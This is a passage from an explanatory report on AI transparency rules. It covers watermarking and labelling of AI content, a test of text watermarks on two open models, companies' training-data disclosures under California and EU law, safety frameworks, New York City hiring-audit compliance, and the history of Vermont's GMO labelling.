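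Resemble AI has an interest in finding a large problem, and its software can make mistakes. The 3,379 files it flagged were one in eleven, which implies about 37,000 files in total. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine files, over half of the 3,379 would be false alarms. That would still leave about 1,600 adverts with AI media, and only two disclosures among them. Many of these adverts may have broken no rule, because the EU's duty covers only deepfakes and only adverts that reach people in the EU. But a disclosure rate this low is consistent with what we would expect from the earlier advertising experiments, since labels reduce clicks on adverts.

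Platforms in one country may not label AI content that was marked to meet another country's rules. Files from Kling, a Chinese image and video generator, carried a visible watermark and a metadata tag of the kind China requires, but no Content Credentials that the researchers could verify. The four networks labelled one of seven Kling uploads and all seven from Google's Gemini. The tag can't fully explain Kling's low rate, because the networks labelled three of four uploads from HappyHorse, a Chinese video generator whose file had the same kind of tag.

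Nobody seems to have run a comparable independent test of platforms inside China, although China's rules place more duties on platforms than the EU's do. No published test uses data from after 2 December, when the EU's grace period for older generators ended.

### Which failures look strategic?

Meta sits on the steering committee of C2PA, the coalition behind Content Credentials, yet Indicator found in March that Meta's generator didn't seem to attach them. In September, Meta's image still carried only ordinary metadata, according to *Drowning in AI Slop*. Meta is unlikely to lack the ability, since OpenAI, Google and Adobe attach Content Credentials to millions of files and Meta is larger than Adobe. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that the platforms had the talent to implement the standard and only needed "the will to prioritize it".

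Meta's use of only one marking format looks more like low priority than gaming. The format has been public for years and uses the same vocabulary as OpenAI and Google. Any network could have read it. Pinterest did, and by September TikTok labelled Meta's picture too. IPTC recommends that generators use both formats, but Meta gained little by leaving one out, except that its pictures went unlabelled on some rival networks. What Meta does now is a better test, because it has signed the EU code, which normally requires signed metadata and a watermark, and it can no longer point to the grace period.

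In 2025, TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. The simplest explanation is that it did the easy part first, since it didn't need to read a mark to know what its own tool had made. A network trying to protect itself from the drawbacks of labels would have labelled rivals' videos and left its own alone.

Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped create the standard, told Indicator that many platforms read Content Credentials but sometimes use them internally without showing users anything. A company that does this knows a picture came from AI and decides not to tell viewers, so it can't use cost or technical failure as an excuse. Parsons named no company and expected more platforms to display the information soon.

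Platforms have an honest reason to be cautious about labelling, because a mark can show that AI touched a file without showing how much. In 2024 Meta labelled some real photographs "Made with AI" after small edits, and changed the wording to "AI info" when photographers complained. A wrong label can also be hard to undo. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies, found only two that let people appeal when their work is wrongly labelled as AI-generated, Pinterest and Vimeo.

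Companies are most open to criticism when they claim to use a mark that nobody else can check for. Meta has said since 2023 that its images carry an invisible watermark, but Rijsbosch and colleagues couldn't test this because Meta hadn't shared the detector. Such a watermark can help Meta clean its own training data, but fact checkers can't use it. The usual defence of keeping a detector private is that a public one also helps people who want to evade it. The EU code's drafters accepted that argument only in part. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the code makes free public detectors the default and allows restricted access only for free-form text. A signatory can therefore no longer cite the need for secrecy to withhold an image detector.

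Even a full set of public detectors would be hard to use. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that all run the same open model, each with its own watermark key. Anyone checking a suspicious post would need to run a hundred detectors. Each company would have met its duty, but the public would have no practical way to identify AI content. Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency as Architecture*, argue that the law causes this problem by requiring marks to be "interoperable" without defining the word. The code's February 2027 deadline for detection across providers should help, at least among companies that have signed.

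### Text watermarks on two open models

Text is harder to check than images, because readers can't see a watermark in text and hardly anyone has a detector. In September 2026, no public tool could test Claude or Gemini directly. Nemecek and colleagues therefore ran SynthID-Text, the Google method that Anthropic adapted, on two open models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They concluded from two comparisons that the watermark does little harm to quality.

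For prose, they gave each model 500 open-ended questions and collected three answers to each. The first had a watermark. The second had no watermark but used the same random seed, the number that fixes the element of chance in a model's choice of words. The third had no watermark and a different seed, to show how much two ordinary answers differ. They had decided in advance how large a difference would count.

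The watermark changed perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another model, by 0.3% on each model, compared with 1.5% from changing the seed on Llama. In blind comparisons by an AI judge, watermarked answers won 50.1% of the time on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama, where 50% is a draw. These results were all within the limits the researchers set, which supports the companies' claim that readers won't notice a difference in prose.

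The code test used 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. On Gemma, 61.8% of watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of unwatermarked programs. On Llama, 60.7% of watermarked programs passed, compared with 63.8% of unwatermarked ones, a small drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The watermark's bigger weakness was that the detector often missed it. The researchers set the detector to flag 1% of unwatermarked texts by mistake and then counted how many watermarked ones it caught:

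| Type and length of text | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Prose, 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |

The detector was barely better than guessing on code. Given one watermarked and one unwatermarked program, it would score the watermarked one higher about 55% of the time on Gemma and 57% on Llama. A programming language leaves a model so little choice that, in more than a quarter of cases overall, the program was identical with and without the watermark.

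The EU code requires a watermark on text longer than 200 tokens. At that length, this detector missed three in five watermarked texts, so a company could follow the code and still be unable to recognise most of its own short answers. Companies may do better in practice, because the test used a simple scoring method and Google has released a more sophisticated one. The test also covered only two fairly small models, in English.

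Even a low error rate matters when many people use a detector. Suppose a university checks 10,000 pieces of homework of about 400 tokens each, and 1,000 of them are watermarked. At the rates in the table, the detector would catch about 570 of those and wrongly flag 90 of the other 9,000, so roughly one in seven flagged pieces would be a false alarm.

### What outsiders can't check about Claude

Anthropic said its watermark has no practical effect on quality and that readers can't tell the difference. Nemecek and colleagues sorted these and other assurances by what it would take to confirm them.

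| Anthropic's assurance | What outsiders know | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| The watermark adds no hidden characters and no billable tokens | Anyone can check, and checks so far agree | Nothing more |
| It doesn't affect quality, and readers can't notice it | Broadly true of the published method on two open models | Claude's answers with and without the watermark |
| It survives light editing | Usually true of the published method | A detector that gives a score and not just a verdict |
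| It doesn't identify a user, an organisation or a conversation | The published method carries no such information | An independent audit of Anthropic's secret keys |

The last assurance is the hardest to verify. Anthropic could identify customers without adding anything to the text, by giving each one a different key and later checking which key matches. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it used separate keys or one key for everyone. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, but it can't prove that it doesn't by publishing samples of text.

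Outsiders also can't tell how much of Claude's text carries a usable watermark. A company could have good reason to switch the watermark off where the next word is easy to predict, as in code, because the watermark can damage code and is hard to detect there. No provider has disclosed whether it does this or for what share of its output. A company that wanted to do the minimum to comply could easily save effort here, because outsiders can't distinguish a missing watermark from a faint one.

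Google has published more evidence than Anthropic. It compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers across nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no difference in user feedback. But Google ran the test itself, published only totals, and used a setting that in theory leaves the quality of each answer unchanged. OpenAI also tested its watermark before introducing it in the EU, and *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that editing weakened it. Publishing this unflattering result makes OpenAI more believable, though outsiders still can't repeat the test.

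Nemecek and colleagues argue that this secrecy is a choice, because a company could produce matching samples by changing one setting. They add that publishing the watermark's settings wouldn't help anyone remove it. When they wrote, Anthropic had been watermarking text for only a few weeks and had promised a public detection service, so a delay was understandable, but it was less so by the EU's deadline. On 2 December, Byrne reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule* (2026) that large technology companies were still struggling to let people check text. Scott Aaronson, who worked on text watermarking at OpenAI, said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors.

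When detectors become available, they will reveal less than most people expect. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark shows that Claude was involved, not who wrote the text. As Stan points out, a proofread email can carry the hidden mark while an article written entirely by AI lawfully appears without a visible label. Anthropic will also set the detector's threshold and decide who may use it. Someone who loses a job over a cover letter that she wrote and Claude corrected would have to complain to the company that built the detector.

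## What do AI companies put in the documents they must publish?

Anyone with the right detector can check an image for a watermark, but no tool can show whether a paragraph about training data is complete, because only the company knows what it left out. A law can require a heading such as "sources of the datasets", but the company decides what to write beneath it. Viewers may notice a missing label on a video, but hardly anyone reads the legal pages of an AI developer's website, so the company loses almost no customers by publishing a thin document.

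### Twelve items in California

Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post documentation about their training data. The law covers systems released since January 2022, apart from a few used only for security, aviation or national defence. Its text, which the legal site FindLaw reproduces, lists twelve items that the documentation must include. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words:

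| Item in the statute | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners' data, and data from users, trainers and researchers; no names |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world |
| Number of data points, in ranges if necessary | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
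| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | Some "may be" under copyright; some is in the public domain |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | No direct answer |
| Whether it includes personal information | Some data "may" |
| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | Some data "may" |
| Whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why | Yes, with "a variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
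| When the developer collected the data | From about 2018 until now |
| When it first used the data | 2021 |
| Whether it used synthetic data | Yes |

Six of the twelve items begin with "whether". OpenAI answered two of these outright and three with "may". It did not answer the sixth, whether it had bought or licensed any dataset. A novelist who wants to know whether OpenAI trained on her books learns only that some of its data may be under copyright.

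A more orderly document isn't necessarily more informative. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) follows the statute's list with numbered headings. Under the heading on sources and owners, the company acknowledged using licensed data, along with publicly accessible and proprietary datasets, but named none of them. Under the heading on purpose, it wrote that the data furthers its mission to build AI that combines emotional and raw intelligence. Anthropic also chose a more structured format than OpenAI, according to *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) by the law firm Goodwin.

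Goodwin observed that many developers had been waiting for the big companies to publish their statements and would probably base their own on them. An industry can settle on a minimal format this way before any court has interpreted the law.

Companies can defend their brevity by pointing to the statute, which requires only a "high-level summary". Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "high-level", and the law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that it sets no specific penalty. Most of OpenAI's answers therefore comply minimally, and a regulator would struggle to call them violations. The missing answer about purchases and licences is harder to defend, because it would have taken only one sentence.

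### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general shortly before the law took effect. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, sets out its two main arguments, that the law takes trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in violation of the First. xAI compares the information to the formula for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters call it an "ingredient label", as Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*, reports.

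On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case against it continues. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) reports his reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality and reliability. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that he ruled only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the law remains in force in the meantime. Outside groups, including the Knight Institute at Columbia University, filed briefs in July. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a background page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, said to expect an opinion later in 2026.

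Nobody could copy a model from the published statements, which weakens xAI's comparison. But California's law, unlike the EU's rules, makes no provision for trade secrets, and a court could read "sources or owners" more strictly than OpenAI has.

### The EU's form

The EU also requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, but they must use a standard form with tick boxes. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary is meant to increase transparency and so help people, including copyright holders, enforce their rights. To protect trade secrets, companies need only give broad ranges for the amount of data and don't have to identify the owners of licensed works. They must name large public datasets, their own crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) and any AI models on the market that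 they used to generate synthetic data. They must also complete the form in good faith.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a single model in seven pages and discloses much more than the company's California page.

| | California statement, all systems | EU summary, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Trillions of tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
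| Images | No figure | More than 1 billion |
| Audio and video | No figure | More than 1 million hours of each |
| Public dataset named | None | Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages |
| Crawler named | None | GPTBot |
| Start of data collection | About 2018 | About March 2013, for crawled data |
| Licences from rightsholders | No direct answer | "Other" |
| Websites crawled | None | Broad categories |

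The form produced real facts where it offered boxes or required a name. But a company can get around even a box, as OpenAI did on the licensing question. It ticked "Other" rather than "yes" or "no", an option that appears beside none of the document's other yes-or-no questions, and explained that its partnerships "may include" access to content that isn't public.

The largest gap concerns websites. A footnote in the European Commission's notice calls for a list of the top 10% of domain names by volume of scraped content, or the top 5% or top 1,000 for small companies. OpenAI wrote that its most relevant sources include research and patent repositories, legal and government resources, and "community and general-interest sites". A newspaper can't tell from this description whether its site would be on such a list.

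The notice is partly to blame, because its main text describes the same item as a summary in "narrative form". *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that companies also didn't know whether to count the top 10% separately for text, images and other media. That could explain why two companies' lists differ in length, but not why a company names no sites at all. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reports that none of the summaries the lab's team at Trinity College Dublin had found by 7 August named the specific websites the company crawled.

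### Late, then on time

The EU's duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not fine anyone over it until a year later. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026. They found four, from the AI company Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also found a Microsoft document that resembled the EU's form for these summaries, in which Microsoft had answered a question about public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

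Instead of completing the form, OpenAI and Google put very brief descriptions of training data in the model cards (technical summaries) for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. Both companies told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements. That may have been true, but much smaller organisations had already completed the form.

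The dates on OpenAI's documents suggest that enforcement led it to finish its training summaries on time. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked as the first version and dated 30 July 2026, three days before fines became possible. The summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated 2 September, the day before that model's launch. OpenAI was therefore able to finish a summary by launch day once it could be fined for lateness, though months of practice may also have helped.

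By 2 December, AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to lack one. It grades the summaries on transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find and act on it).

| Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, a French start-up | A+ and A | A+ |
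| Swiss AI Initiative | A and B+ | A+ |
| Nvidia | B and C+ | C+ |
| Google | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | C+ and C | D+ |
| Meta | C | D+ |
| Midjourney | D | D+ |

The grades come from up to 242 checks. An evaluator scores each item 1, 0.5 or 0, multiplies the score by a weight for importance and averages the results, and a second person verifies the scores. The method treats optional fields as compulsory, so a company that supplies only what the law requires loses marks. The comparison also favours organisations with little to hide. Bria AI trains only on licensed images, for which the form requires few details, so it earned a high grade without facing the awkward disclosure choices of a company that has crawled much of the web.

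Some of the 46 gaps may be lawful too, because one summary can sometimes cover related models. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and outsiders don't know enough about how the two models are related to say whether Sol needed its own. According to the tracker, the AI Office is investigating compliance. It can impose fines as large as those for missing marks.

### Safety documents that companies write for themselves

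California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives companies even more freedom over content. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the models requiring the most computing power. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and what it does if a model becomes dangerous. For each new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Pao and colleagues note that a system card, the report on a model's tests that many developers already publish, can serve as the transparency report.

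Under SB 53, companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Some redactions help the public, since a detailed account of how a model could assist a poisoner would be dangerous to publish. But readers can't check whether a company removed dangerous details or an embarrassing test result.

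SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a company can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk but had not added the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the group believed OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. OpenAI had written the disputed sentence itself and could rewrite it, provided it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

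Companies' frameworks were weak before the law made them compulsory. In late 2025, the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework combining the best parts of all twelve would have scored only 52%. SaferAI's criteria are more demanding than anything in SB 53, so a company could score badly and still comply fully with the law.

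### Has transparency improved?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford University, is the longest-running attempt to measure what AI developers disclose. It gives each company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as revealing how much computing power it used for training. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that the 2023 edition had ten indicators on data, including its size and whether it contained copyrighted material.

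The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. It rose in 2024 partly because the researchers began inviting companies to submit reports, and many disclosed facts they had never published before. In 2025 the researchers replaced many indicators, made others stricter and added secretive companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which each scored 14, so the average would have fallen even if no company had changed its behaviour.

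The addition of new companies can't explain why Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. The new criteria were possible to meet, since IBM scored 95. Some leading companies most likely did become more secretive, though by less than the averages suggest. All three editions came out before AB 2013 and SB 53 took effect, so they can't show what those laws achieved.

Missing paperwork doesn't necessarily mean a company is secretive. IBM is the most open company in the index, but the AI Accountability Lab lists four of IBM's Granite models among those without an EU summary. IBM may have failed to file a form that far more secretive rivals completed.

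### The missing audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly bias audit, post the results on their website and notify applicants. But employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell students to look for employers' audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers to catch mistakes, the researchers counted 18 audits and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had posted both.

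The missing audits don't prove that hundreds of employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have an audit that the students couldn't find. It might also have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool. The law covers software only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two firms score applicants with the same program, one that bases 60% of its decision on the score and 40% on an interview needs an audit, but one that reverses those percentages doesn't. Outsiders can't see the percentages. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

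Another possible explanation is that some employers commissioned audits, disliked the results and kept them private. The audits report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were below that threshold. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools, perhaps most, fall below it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in the study had already taken down a report with ratios below 0.8.

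Hiding a bad audit can be cheaper for a company than posting it. The penalty for a single violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case.

The city did little to change that calculation. Its consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints. The state comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

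The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems. All 32 companies came from lists by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union of companies that had already published an audit, so the review scrutinised companies that had tried to comply and missed those that had published nothing. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, but Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. It argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but such evidence is hard to find under a law that lets employers stay silent.

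### One document or several?

OpenAI writes documents for several governments but hasn't given all of them the most detailed version. Its California page points readers only to OpenAI's system cards, though it could easily link to the EU summary without revealing any secret. Each document contains roughly what its own rule requires, so Californians learn less from the page written for them than from the one written for Europeans.

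Companies are more likely to reuse a document where the rules require similar content. One system card can satisfy both California and New York, and a company will probably write it to meet the stricter requirement on each point, because keeping two versions of a technical report makes mistakes more likely. Likewise, California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York will allow 72 hours, so a company with one reporting procedure will use the shorter deadline. Public descriptions of training data have instead been vague, because neither AB 2013 nor the open text fields in the EU form force a company to be specific.

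A company's disclosures to different governments can seem to contradict each other. OpenAI told California that it started collecting data in about 2018, but gave the EU a crawling period that starts in March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. Both statements may be accurate if the earlier date refers to web pages that someone else had archived, but a lawyer suing OpenAI would still ask about the difference.

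Pao and colleagues, who are corporate lawyers, expect comparisons between companies' public statements and their regulatory filings to become a serious legal risk, citing the case of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company. In October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although it was required to give regulators a full account. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a judge compared the public statements with the regulatory record and allowed key claims to proceed. An AI company that reported a safety incident to California and then played it down to investors would face the same legal risk.

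The threat should deter lies, but it also encourages companies to be vague. In the Cruise case, the judge allowed legal claims over the phrase "Level 4 autonomy", which has a technical definition, but not over "fully driverless". Pao and colleagues advise companies to use plain, non-technical language in public and to check investor statements for words such as "all" and "every". A company's lawyers could make all its documents consistent by removing any statement specific enough to be wrong.

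### Why companies keep it short

Companies most often cite trade secrets as their reason for withholding details. A rival could learn something from the exact mixture of sources in a training set, which is why the EU form requires only ranges. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the name of a public archive that much of the industry uses. xAI has published EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and a voice model while fighting California's law, so it evidently accepts disclosing some information about its data when the form doesn't require the details it wants to protect.

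Security is a good reason to redact a safety report and a weaker one to hide data sources. Disclosing sources does carry some risk, because someone who knew which small websites a developer took training data from could plant false or malicious text there for the next model to learn.

Litigation is probably the main reason companies leave the names of sources out of their summaries. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab found that none of the sources at issue in AI training lawsuits appeared in the summaries it had read by August. A defendant has an obvious reason not to publish a list of possible plaintiffs. But the EU wrote its rule partly so that rightsholders could find out whether they had a claim, so a company that leaves out names to avoid lawsuits defeats the rule's purpose, which comes close to gaming.

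Outsiders could test which reason matters to a particular company by checking how it responds when rightsholders ask whether it scraped and trained on a given site. The European Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that providers answer. A company worried only about competitors could keep its full list private and still answer a newspaper that asks about its own pages.

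## Do companies push for one weaker rule?

A company that must write separate training-data documents for California and the EU can also spend money to get the rules replaced. A company can already build one product to the strictest disclosure rule and sell it everywhere, so the reason companies usually give for wanting a single rule, that many rules are expensive, is only partly true for disclosure. Replacing several rules with one equally strict rule saves money only if the old rules conflicted, required separate paperwork, or let rivals do less in some places.

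In the earlier example with three markets, the company's cheapest lawful choice cost €10 million a year. If all three markets adopted the strictest rule, it would pay up to €12 million a year, and if all three required only a hidden mark, it would pay €2 million. A single weak rule would therefore save the company €8 million a year, while a single strict rule would probably save it nothing. If the weak rule would last ten years, a one-in-ten chance of winning it would justify spending up to €8 million on a campaign. Rivals would get the same saving without paying for the campaign, so companies often share the cost through a trade association.

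### Vermont's four weeks

In May 2014 Vermont passed Act 120, which required a written label on packaged food made with genetic engineering from 1 July 2016. A company that left the label off risked a fine of up to $1,000 a day for each product. Vermont has about 0.2% of the American population.

The food industry had already spent heavily to stop such labels. Voters in California in 2012 and Washington State in 2013 narrowly rejected them after campaigns in which opponents far outspent supporters. In Washington, the Grocery Manufacturers Association spent about $11 million of its members' money without naming the companies that had provided it. The state's attorney general sued, and in 2022 the state's supreme court upheld an $18 million penalty against the association for breaking campaign disclosure law.

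The association also sued Vermont, but in April 2015 a federal judge declined to suspend the labelling requirement. That July the House voted 275 to 150 for a bill that would have barred states from requiring labels and kept labelling voluntary. A similar bill failed in the Senate in March 2016. Within about a week, General Mills, Kellogg's and ConAgra announced that they would label their products nationwide. General Mills said it could not label for one state without significantly raising its customers' costs.

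Campbell Soup wanted a single rule but not a weak one. In January 2016 it announced that it supported a compulsory national label, would add the disclosure to its own packages, and would stop backing groups that opposed compulsory labels.

Congress then passed a compromise, which President Obama signed on 29 July 2016, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect. Unlike the House bill, it made disclosure compulsory nationwide. But it immediately barred states from requiring their own labels, and it let companies disclose through a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The Grocery Manufacturers Association had launched such a code, SmartLabel, seven months earlier.

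| | Vermont's Act 120 | Federal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Words on the package | Words, a symbol, a scannable code or a number to text |
| Term | "Produced with genetic engineering" | "Bioengineered" |
| Sugar and oil from engineered crops | Label | No label if tests can't find modified material |
| Accidental content allowed | 0.9% of the product | 5% of each ingredient |
| Penalty | Up to $1,000 a day per product | No fines |
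| Compulsory from | July 2016 | January 2022 |

The federal standard extended labelling to more than 300 million people whose states had no labelling law in force, but in most other respects it was weaker than Vermont's law. For five and a half years after Congress overrode that law, no American company had to disclose anything about genetic engineering, though some kept their labels.

### Could shoppers use the codes?

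Congress had told the Department of Agriculture to check whether shoppers could use the codes. A 2017 study for the department by the consultancy Deloitte found that 85% of participants had technical trouble, and many didn't realise that the code led to information about the food. The department accepted that codes alone gave shoppers too little access, which obliged it to provide comparable alternatives. It responded by letting companies print a number to text instead, but they could still use only a code.

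In September 2022 a federal judge in California ruled that this broke the law but left the department's rules in force. In October 2025 an appeals court held that he should have struck down the rules on codes and text messages. It also rejected the exemption for highly refined foods.

The 85% figure is probably out of date, because most phones can now read a code with the camera. But a shopper still has to scan each package, so comparing ten cereals this way takes far longer than reading a few words on each.

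### Did the words hurt sales?

Before the labels appeared, a study for the Corn Refiners Association, an industry group, estimated that they would cost each household $1,050 a year, assuming companies replaced their ingredients. A study for the campaign group Consumers Union estimated $2.30 per person.

The outcome in Vermont was closer to the lower estimate. In *Science Advances* in 2018, Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk reported that opposition to genetically engineered food fell by 19% in Vermont, relative to the rest of the country, after labels appeared. In *Marketing Science* in 2023, Aaron Adalja, Jūra Liaukonytė and colleagues found that compulsory labels had no direct effect on demand, but that the political debate did. Differences in awareness linked to state legislation explained 36% of the differences in how readily shoppers took up new products labelled "non-GMO".

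Sugar was an exception. Colin Carter and Aleks Schaefer found in 2019 that beet sugar, which in America comes almost entirely from genetically engineered plants, lost value relative to cane sugar, which isn't engineered. The two are almost identical chemically, so a buyer who disliked the label could switch to cane and lose nothing. All these studies depend on a law that was in force for a month in one small state. Still, they suggest that a label costs a company most when a rival sells much the same thing without one, and AI-generated stock photographs would have such rivals.

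### SB 1000 in California's legislature

SB 1000, which rewrote California's AI Transparency Act in 2026, only partly repeats what happened in Vermont. Lawmakers removed the visible label, a technology trade association praised them for it, and nobody filed an objection to the bill as a whole. But the bill also extended the Act to thousands of smaller companies.

State senator Josh Becker, who wrote the original Act, introduced SB 1000 in February. It passed the Senate by 33 votes to 1 in May and the Assembly by 72 to 0 in August. Lawmakers had hoped to change the Act before it took effect on 2 August, but the bill became law only on 30 September.

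Becker's reasons appear in the bill analyses that CalMatters reproduces. He argued that a visible label on some content implies that everything else is authentic, and that some marking methods don't yet survive compression or deliberate attack. Under a 2025 law, platforms only have to read marks that fit common standards, but the original Act let generators use other marks, which viewers might never have seen. He also argued that the million-user threshold was unnecessary because marking costs little compared with developing a model. The Senate Rules Committee (2026) added that visible labels would be easy to fake, and that removing the threshold would extend the Act to people who download and modify open-source generators.

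TechNet, a technology trade association, took a "support if amended" position. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), it welcomed the preference for hidden marks over "unfeasible manifest labeling requirements". It asked for three further changes: an exemption for generators sold to businesses, looser limits on the data that companies may keep from their verification tools, and a rule making customers who license a model directly responsible. The final text has no business exemption and still limits data to what is strictly necessary, but it makes licensees more directly responsible.

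The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which campaigns for AI transparency, also said it would support the bill if it was amended. It objected to losing the visible option, which it called the most accessible way for people to tell where content came from, but lawmakers still dropped the option. The analyses list no opposition, which means only that no organisation formally opposed the bill. They also describe many conversations with stakeholders and negotiations with industry, which have no public transcript.

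| Change | Effect on the law |
|---|---|
| Covers every generator open to the public, whatever its size | Stronger |
| Marks must fit recognised industry standards | Stronger, because platforms can ignore any that don't |
| Marks must distinguish creating content from altering it | Stronger |
| No exemption for films, television, streaming or "interactive experiences" | Stronger |
| Providers needn't offer a visible label | Weaker |
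| The whole marking duty applies only where "technically feasible" | Weaker, though the old text also excused what wasn't "reasonable" |
| A provider can warn a customer who breaks the rules instead of ending the licence | Weaker, though it must report customers who don't comply |
| Courts must drop earlier lawsuits over conduct that the new text allows | Weaker |

TechNet's claim of "unfeasible" is hard to accept because China requires providers to add visible labels, and nine of the 50 image generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested before the law took effect already added them. Becker's argument about unlabelled content is better, but experiments have found the effect it describes to be small. The same problem will arise again in January 2027, when large platforms must show users the marks they detect on some content and will have nothing to show on the rest.

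The public lost less from the deletion than it might seem, because the original Act only made companies offer the label to the person generating the content, and anyone who wanted to pass off a fake as real would have declined it. In exchange, the law now covers small image apps, which had the worst record of adding hidden marks. SB 1000 strengthened California's rules on marks that software can detect but weakened its rules on labels that people can see unaided. That suited the large AI companies, which already used hidden marks.

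### Europe's extra four months

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving AI generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks the AI Act requires. The European Parliament wanted the extension to end in November 2026, and lawmakers settled on 2 December 2026, four months after the original date.

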